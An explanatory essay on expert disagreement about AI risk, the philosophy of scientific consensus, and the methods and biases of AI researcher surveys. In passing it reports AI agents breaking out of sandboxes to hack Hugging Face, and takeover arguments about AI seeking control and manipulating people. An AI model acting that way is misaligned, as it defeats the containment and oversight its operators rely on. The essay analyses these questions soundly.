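# Is there a scientific consensus on AI risk, and how should disagreement affect what is said in public?

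## What a scientific consensus on AI risk would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe, how it would happen, and how likely it is. Leading researchers are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. In November 2026 Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). Later that month Bengio also warned of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*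 (Forlini, 2026).

A two-to-one split among three people settles very little. The field could still have a consensus despite one eminent dissenter. To say whether it does, we need to know what the experts are supposed to agree about, what kind of agreement would count, and who the experts are.

### The harms in dispute

"AI risk" is a loose name for the possible harms of AI systems, and people who use it often have different harms in mind.

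In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into a computer network or make a weapon, and the system does what they want. A government or company that used AI to seize power would also be misusing it. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2017 of the danger of power concentrating in the hands of "the wrong people, the wrong governments". The remark appears in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of quotations up to early 2024 whose compilers warn of strong selection bias.

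AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. A system may fail, or it may pursue goals that its makers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that if a machine is more intelligent than people and its objectives differ from theirs, the machine will achieve its objectives and people will not achieve theirs. Hinton adds that a system that can set its own subgoals will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal, and that a system much smarter than people could get that control by manipulating them. The feared result is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

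Social and economic harms, such as discrimination, lost jobs and damage to democratic politics, come mostly from the ordinary use of AI and are spread over many people. Some researchers think the argument about extinction draws attention away from these harms. When Hinton began his public warnings, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected in Fortune (2023) that he was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, to worry about something further off.

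### Five things to agree on

Experts could agree on five separate points about any of these harms: that the risk exists, how an AI system would cause the harm (the mechanism), how probable the harm is, how bad it would be, and what to do about it. The mechanism is part of the nature of the risk, while the probability and size of the harm together make up its severity. In public argument, people often treat agreement on the first point as agreement on the rest, as though anyone who accepts that AI is dangerous also accepts that it will probably kill people and that governments should halt it.

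Almost every researcher would agree that AI carries risks, so you learn little from a researcher's signature under that statement. LeCun, for example, wrote in 2019 that there would "no doubt" be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost their wings. He denied only that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident.

People already disagree about the mechanism, even where they agree on the facts. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun accepts that this happened. He told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. On his account the mechanism is bad engineering, which can be fixed. Someone who starts from Russell's argument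 would examine the same break-in for signs of an objective that nobody intended.

Agreement on mechanism still leaves probability open. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher behind the method of training chatbots on human feedback, shares much of Hinton's picture of how people might lose control. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) gives his figure from that month as 15% over three years, beside Hinton's estimate of December 2024, which was 10–20% over thirty years. The two numbers look alike, but if we spread each evenly over its period, Christiano's comes to about 5.3% a year and Hinton's to between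 0.4% and 0.7%. Kept up for thirty years, Christiano's rate would give about 80%. (Neither man claimed a constant rate; the arithmetic only puts the figures on one scale.)

The estimates also refer to different events, one to catastrophic loss of control and the other to extinction. Christiano's later and more alarming figure, about 50%, assumed that laboratories would build as fast as they can and nobody would intervene. People in the field call any such number a p(doom), which hides these differences. Even one person's estimate can be hard to establish. For example, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI is extremely dangerous, puts Hinton's own assessment above 50%.

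How bad the outcome would be is a separate question. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems, instead of people, decide what happens on Earth, which leaves open whether anyone survives and in what condition. Hinton hopes for a version in which people do well. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he wants developers to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, so that it keeps protecting them even though it is more capable than they are. No one has a reliable method for doing this. Two researchers could both put the chance of losing human control at 15% and still disagree about whether it would mean extinction, permanent subjection or something tolerable.

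People can support the same remedy while disagreeing about the risk. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, said in 2018 that the probability of machines escaping control any time soon was "pretty low"; he worried instead that people were giving more and more power to machines they could not secure. In March 2023 he nonetheless signed the same open letter as Russell and Bengio, which called for a pause in training very large AI systems. Even Hinton's and LeCun's positions on regulation overlap somewhat. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) reported that Hinton wants developers to demonstrate a model's safety to an independent body before release, much as drug makers must. LeCun said in 2023 that he supported regulating products that reach the public, but not research. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that, given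 proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Both men might support a modest law on product safety, but that would not mean they agree about the danger.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Suppose a poll found that most AI researchers did agree on one of the five, say that the probability of an existential catastrophe is above 10%. Outsiders would learn what AI researchers believe, but not necessarily anything about AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines a scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. Evidence is rigorous if it comes from transparent, replicable and sound methods. A majority in a poll, however large, does not meet this definition on its own.

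The philosopher Boaz Miller's 2013 paper *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives the fullest account of what is needed besides agreement. Miller asks when someone who cannot check a claim may infer it from experts' agreement. He answers that shared knowledge must be the best explanation for that agreement, and he describes three other explanations to rule out.

Experts can agree without knowing the truth. They may be right by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a broken watch. They may also share an error that they are in no position to notice. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper had seemed to refute the rival bacterial theory, accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies were selling patented antacids. These separate pressures all favored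 the acid theory until Barry Marshall infected himself with the responsible bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. Finally, experts may agree in public for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. If AI researchers hid their disagreements for similar reasons, whether to stress the risk or to play it down, their unanimity would not count as evidence.

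Miller proposes three conditions that together make these explanations unlikely. A community can meet each condition to varying degrees.

He calls the first condition social calibration. The parties must share standards of evidence, a formalism, and a basic scheme of what the world contains, but they need not share an interpretation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, yet they all use the same mathematics, and their consensus covers what that mathematics entails about experiments. Agreement on vague words does not meet the condition. An opinion poll typically doesn't either, because people may understand the question differently and may give the same answer for reasons they don't share. AI risk meets the condition poorly because machine-learning researchers share a mathematics of training, but have none for deriving from a training run how a system more capable than its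 makers would behave. The estimates above also show how loosely "catastrophe" is defined.

The next condition is apparent consilience, which means that varied lines of evidence must all seem to support the claim, and the community must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller rejects the stronger requirement that experts be independent, which he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, because scientists who divide up the work and criticise each other's results are not independent and are probably more reliable as a result. He wants to exclude agreement that comes from a single method or guru. Arguments about goals, experiments on present systems and incidents such as the July break-in are varied lines of evidence, but not everyone yet thinks they support the same conclusion.

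Social diversity is the third condition, and Miller defends it with a thought experiment. Studies of several different kinds all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund every one of them. The evidence looks as consilient as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of it. AI research has a similar problem. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, depends extensively on funding from industry, which has its own interests in AI policy. LeCun, on the other side, says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement long preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Each camp can therefore say that the other's agreement has a cause other than the truth. LeCun's complaint is a fair use of Miller's condition, since agreement among people from one movement would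 be weak evidence. Agreement among people with companies to run would be weak evidence for the same reason, and LeCun has himself founded a company, AMI Labs.

Miller allows a consensus to have dissenters. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists deny it. He also argues that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is under 1%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. So LeCun's dissent alone would not refute a consensus. It matters how many researchers share it and whether the field can treat it as marginal.

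### The comparison with climate science

Agreement that human activity is warming the climate is the standard example of a consensus that passes such tests. Naomi Oreskes in 2004, and John Cook and colleagues in 2013, measured it by sorting the abstracts of published papers according to their position on human-caused warming, rather than by polling scientists for their opinions. The research drew on temperature records, ice cores and the physics of carbon dioxide, and came from people in different disciplines using different instruments.

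A similar count of papers on AI and extinction would mostly collect arguments and forecasts. Climate scientists have long series of observations of what they are trying to explain, but nobody has observed an AI takeover. Climate scientists also work from common physics, so two of them with different hunches can run the same model and get the same answer. AI researchers have no accepted model for turning their assumptions into a probability of catastrophe, so they have no shared calculation to check when they disagree about that probability.

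However, the comparison is too harsh on AI if it requires researchers to agree on all five claims, because climate science does not meet that standard. Oreskes and Cook measured agreement on whether the climate is warming and why. That agreement did not settle how bad the damage would be or what governments should spend to prevent it. Even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the science, records disagreements that its authors cannot resolve.

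Some harms of AI, such as discrimination by automated systems, sexual images made without consent and intrusions into computer networks, happen repeatedly, so researchers can count them, compare cases and test explanations. A consensus like the one on climate change looks attainable for these harms through ordinary science. Bommasani asks for roughly this, agreement on specific topics, and says that AI researchers need not agree on everything. It is much harder to see what the comparable evidence would be for extinction.

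### Who the experts are

To count expert opinion, you first need a list of experts. The list is fairly easy to draw up for climate change but harder for AI risk, which is not a discipline in the way climate science is. At least five groups have some claim to be included.

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the usual choice of experts on AI risk. AI Impacts argues that the prominent ones are worth listening to because they often understand the technology best, may see new results early, and often make the decisions that steer the industry. But their daily work is improving the next system, which gives them little practice in predicting what the whole field will produce in ten years or how societies will react. Bengio said in 2018 that takeover scenarios were not realistic and did not fit the way people built AI at the time. Five years later he signed the letter calling for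 a pause. He was a leading expert on neural networks both times, so that expertise alone cannot have determined his view.

Safety researchers study misalignment and loss of control directly, and they know the arguments and experiments better than anyone. Many presumably chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, so a high level of concern among them partly reflects who joined. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, which shows that they are good at assigning probabilities to events. Those tournaments used questions whose answers arrived soon enough to check, and it is unknown whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. A superforecaster also may not know any machine learning.

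Security specialists know how attackers get into systems and how containment fails, which makes them arguably the most relevant experts on an incident like the July break-in. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that same week, giving it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". But security specialists mostly know about human attackers and conventional software, which is of limited help in predicting what goals a trained system will acquire. Social scientists can measure how AI affects employment, discrimination and elections, and can compare this with the effects of earlier technologies, but they have to rely on others for any view of what future systems will be able to do.

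Machine-learning authors polled about extinction are therefore speaking partly outside their own subject, as members of any other group here would be. Miller points out that in lawsuits over mass injuries, epidemiologists and toxicologists bring different types of evidence, from human populations and from animals, and belong to separate professional communities. Similarly, if security specialists, social scientists and machine-learning researchers each reached the same conclusion about an AI danger from their own evidence, their agreement would count for more than a larger majority within any one group.

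## The largest survey series of AI researchers

Many of the figures people quote for AI researchers' views on extinction come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, so the results describe that group and not safety researchers, forecasters or security specialists.

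### The latest round

The newest answers, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are already fairly old. The team collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so nobody who answered knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. (AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, since its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

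The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported the results in detail in October 2026. The survey team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 responses left to analyse.

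The general question about extinction also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The team pooled the answers to this question and two variants of it, for a total of 1,489. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from Smartmania, gives the same median and rounds the mean to 18%. A headline could truthfully say that about half of the researchers who answered see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, or that about half see a smaller chance.

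Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easy to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The shares were lower, at 46% and 43%, for two scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals. These answers reflect both likelihood and severity, since a person may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely.

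Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Thirty-four percent chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower one. (Portfolio does not account for the remaining 3%.) In 2023, 39% had wanted faster progress and 35% slower. The share wanting slower progress has not grown, although the share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. At least in the 2023 wording, respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Opinion was still split, even though this assumption removes a common reason for opposing a slowdown, which is that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones.

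Respondents agreed more about safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. But AI Impacts defines safety research broadly, as any AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than improve capabilities, so the 72% may include researchers who care only about deepfakes or biased hiring software.

### What the extinction questions ask

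The fullest description of the method is in the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To keep the survey short and to see how much wording matters, they give different questions to different people at random. For extinction they used three versions in 2023:

- The general question asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
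- The control question keeps the outcome but changes the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year question is the general question with a time limit of a hundred years.

Everyone also answers a question about the long run. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2023 answers came out like this:

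| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long run, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The results are fairly steady, but respondents as a group gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from loss of control than to a catastrophe from AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. Still, if researchers thought much of the danger came from misuse, such as engineered viruses, you would expect the estimate for loss of control to be visibly lower. Either they think nearly all of the extreme risk comes from loss of control, or naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine and so raises the estimate.

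Like any p(doom), an answer of 10% to the general question can refer to different events and periods. The question also doesn't specify a mechanism. Even so, other researchers have reused the wording, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question.

### Why the median and the mean differ

A few high answers can produce the gap between the median of 10% and the mean of 18.3%, so the gap is not a sign of error. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 75%. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 10%. The answers add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3%. These invented answers match both published figures, and the two highest account for 115 of the 183 points. If the highest answer were 15% instead of 75%, the mean would fall to 12.3% and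 the median would stay at 10%.

The median is unstable in a different way. If the two people who said 10% had said 5%, the median would have halved to 5%, while the mean would only have fallen to 17.3%. A similar effect in the other direction probably explains why the median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. People mostly answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from one round number to the next as soon as more than half of respondents give the higher number or more. Across the three extinction questions, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023 and 51% did in 2024, so a shift of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median.

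The median can also hide changes in the other answers. The results table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in the 2016 round, which 352 researchers answered. The median was 5% again in 2022 and 2023, but between those two rounds the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. By these measures, AI researchers became less worried during the year in which ChatGPT made the subject famous. The 10% from 2024 answers the general extinction question, so a chart that places it after the 5% from 2016 compares answers to two different questions.

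The median is the middle respondent's estimate. The mean gives every respondent's estimate equal weight, and is more relevant if you think the worried minority might be right. Neither is the probability that "AI researchers" as a body assign to catastrophe, because they do not assign one. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first presented the 2023 results as a preprint, newspapers reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which misrepresented the middle of a very wide spread of estimates as a shared belief.

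Individual answers in 2023 varied widely, and many optimists and pessimists gave some chance to the opposite extreme. Of all respondents, 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of those who were asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers apparently think the public worries for the wrong reasons, even though they themselves see a higher chance of disaster than they would accept from an aircraft.

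### Who answers, and who does not

Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not respond in 2024. For every 1,000 people AI Impacts invited, about 100 responded, and about 51 of them gave an answer of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the other 900 would have given an answer that high, and about 95% if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the response rate alone does not rule out either.

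Non-response bias arises when people's opinions affect whether they answer. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, with roughly 20% of them responding compared with 7% of the rest, it would be about 26%.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that a bias this large is implausible. Her evidence comes from the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The start page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* likewise introduced a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" that would take about fifteen minutes. AI Impacts also pays respondents, typically $50, which attracts people with no particular interest in the subject.

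Researchers who disliked the survey could still leave after opening it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages without answering a question, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the extinction questions were driving sceptics away, more people should have dropped out on reaching those questions.

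Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the topic a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for everyone. Such people seem unlikely to have joined a survey to register their alarm. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest, so committed safety researchers probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample.

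Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate pulls the reported probabilities down.

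This is good evidence that the 5% median in 2023 did not result from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence that the mean and the share giving at least 25% are free of this bias. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so both figures would be too high if such people were more likely to respond. The response rate has also fallen since these checks, from 15% to 10%.

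The 2024 median of 10% is particularly sensitive to who didn't respond. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their views, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of non-respondents. She doubts the number is that high and says the effect would be small anyway. She is right about the share of researchers who give at least 10%: if everyone who declined because of their views would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, that share would drop from 51% to about 46%. But the median would then fall below 10%, probably back to 5%. It is therefore safer to say that roughly half of respondents give at least 10% than to rely on the median.

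Portfolio says that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. A higher response rate would not correct this. These researchers have seen systems that outsiders have not, but the survey doesn't show whether they would have raised or lowered the estimates.

### Two dates for almost the same event

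AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do everything that people do, and the answers are a useful test of how far to trust the risk figures. One question is about HLMI and the other is about full automation of labor, which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two predicted dates should be close together.

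| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

To get these dates, the researchers collect three points from each respondent. As AI Impacts explains for HLMI, half of the respondents say in how many years they expect its probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fits a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages the curves year by year, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is not the date that a typical respondent expects. If half of the researchers were sure of 2035 and the other half were sure of 2100, the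 average would be 50% throughout the decades in between, when none of them expected HLMI to arrive.

Even the form of the HLMI question makes a large difference to the answers. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the two halves are unlikely to have held different views beforehand, and the gap is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from how the question is put.

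The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before estimating full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well make the whole process seem slower. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi gave his account of the 2023 results the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

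AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the same data, treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two attempts to measure the same thing. It recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year, and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much closer to the respondents' collective answers than 2047 alone.

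If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, many respondents probably have no settled forecast and make one up when they see the question. Their estimates of extinction risk may be equally improvised, although these moved much less between wordings. The share giving at least 10% stayed between 38% and 51% on all four questions in 2023. But the four questions are similar, and all of them ask for bare percentages. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but similar answers to four similar questions cannot show that they are.

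The meaning of a risk estimate also depends on when the respondent expects machines to surpass people. Someone who expects this in 2042 and someone who expects it in 2098 can both give 10% to the general question while having very different annual risks in mind for the next twenty years. The hundred-year question helps only a little, because a respondent in 2023 who accepted the full-automation date of 2116 would have had only seven years of the hundred left for a catastrophe after full automation.

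### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He said that almost any result could support alarming conclusions under that assumption.

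He is right about the long-run question. But the direct extinction questions do not require the assumption, since they are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". A respondent who thinks that HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. In 2023, respondents gave higher estimates on those questions than on the long-run question. So the assumption probably did not inflate the results, though asking about extinction at all may have.

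Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asks about human extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that its vagueness draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replies that the different concerns add up to a general reason for care. That does not answer his point about mechanism, and the survey measures how worried researchers are much better than what they are worried about. Even the control question mentions only an inability to control AI systems, leaving respondents to imagine how people would lose control and what would follow.

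Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noticed that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people respond less often than junior ones because they get too much email. Seniority had little effect on the estimates, so a lower response rate among senior people probably didn't skew them much. But the data don't show whether ethics researchers would answer differently. When AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the added venues had views similar to the others', but none of the four additions was an ethics conference.

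Some critics distrust the surveys because of who funded them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation with ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Effective Altruism Funds has also supported AI Impacts. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then feel obliged to introduce bias. The anonymised answers and the full set of questions are public, which makes outright manipulation unlikely. A subtler influence on the choice of questions is harder to rule out, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to think of asking about it.

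A 2025 survey of over 4,000 researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London gives some weight to that worry. Respondents could name their own main concern, and few chose existential risk. Grace considers the survey's method weaker than her own because its response rate was 4%, it does not appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. The first two points are fair. The third is weaker now, since AI Impacts itself dropped 472 of its 2,052 responses in 2024, or 23%, though it gave a clear reason, which was that it had invited those people by mistake. The two results are also compatible, as Portfolio observes, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about something else.

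Dietterich's deeper complaint is that most respondents have not done any careful risk analysis and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees. She calls the estimates rough guesses that should prompt more dedicated analysis, and she does not want people to act on the exact figures. She defends collecting them because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey refutes that claim even if every number is badly calibrated. By the worst-case arithmetic above, at least one in twenty of the researchers invited in 2024 would still have given a probability of 10% or more.

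## Surveys that asked a different question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. This appears to contradict AI Impacts directly. In three other recent surveys, of risk specialists, forecasters and leaders in AI safety, estimates of the probability of serious harm ranged from 0.08% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered, what outcome the question described and how long a period it covered. All four surveys closed before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

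### One worry each

The UCL team found its respondents through an online preprint archive that both academics and company researchers use. The team listed 165,226 authors from papers submitted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. This population is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes engineers who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

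The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final data cover 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, which matches the 4% that Grace criticised. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which seems to explain why a fifth of completed surveys were missing, as Grace noticed. They did not pay respondents, and they assume that people interested in the subject were more likely to answer, but do not estimate by how much.

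One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts into topics, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including "n/a" and "uncategorized", and coded all the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer as the primary coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper reports no test of whether a second coder, working separately, would have chosen the same categories.

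| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; poor performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality; "black box" systems | 3.8% each |
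| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Irresponsibility; uncritical use | 3.0% each |
| Thirty other categories | 2.4% or less each |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth. Among the smaller categories, 1.3% of answers were about environmental damage, 1.4% said that nothing about AI was worrying, and 1.0% expressed fear that progress would stall.

A worry's rank in this table depends on how finely the coders divided it. They split worries about advanced AI into at least five categories: existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these make up 12.0% of answers, or somewhat less because some answers had more than one code. A single category of that size would have been near the top of the table. But the coders also split up worries about how people use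 AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues count nearly 25% of answers in the four categories of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The 3% for existential risk is therefore too low an estimate of how many researchers worry most about advanced AI, but they are a small minority under any grouping.

The categories also give little information about severity. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would presumably fall under "malicious use", along with one who fears fake reviews. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case, and that it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm. The paper's example of "misuse", about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", would fit just as well under "malicious use".

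People's main worry depended partly on what they expected AI to become. The survey asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable but did not define the term, which most people use for AI about as capable as humans in every area. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

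### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they think AI Impacts asks the wrong kind. They argue that asking machine-learning researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also object that the question fixes the subject in advance, so a respondent who thinks the real danger is a few companies gaining too much power can only give a high or low number for somebody else's scenario. The resulting numbers, they say, make it hard to see how uncertain scientists normally are. The team cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for the idea that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

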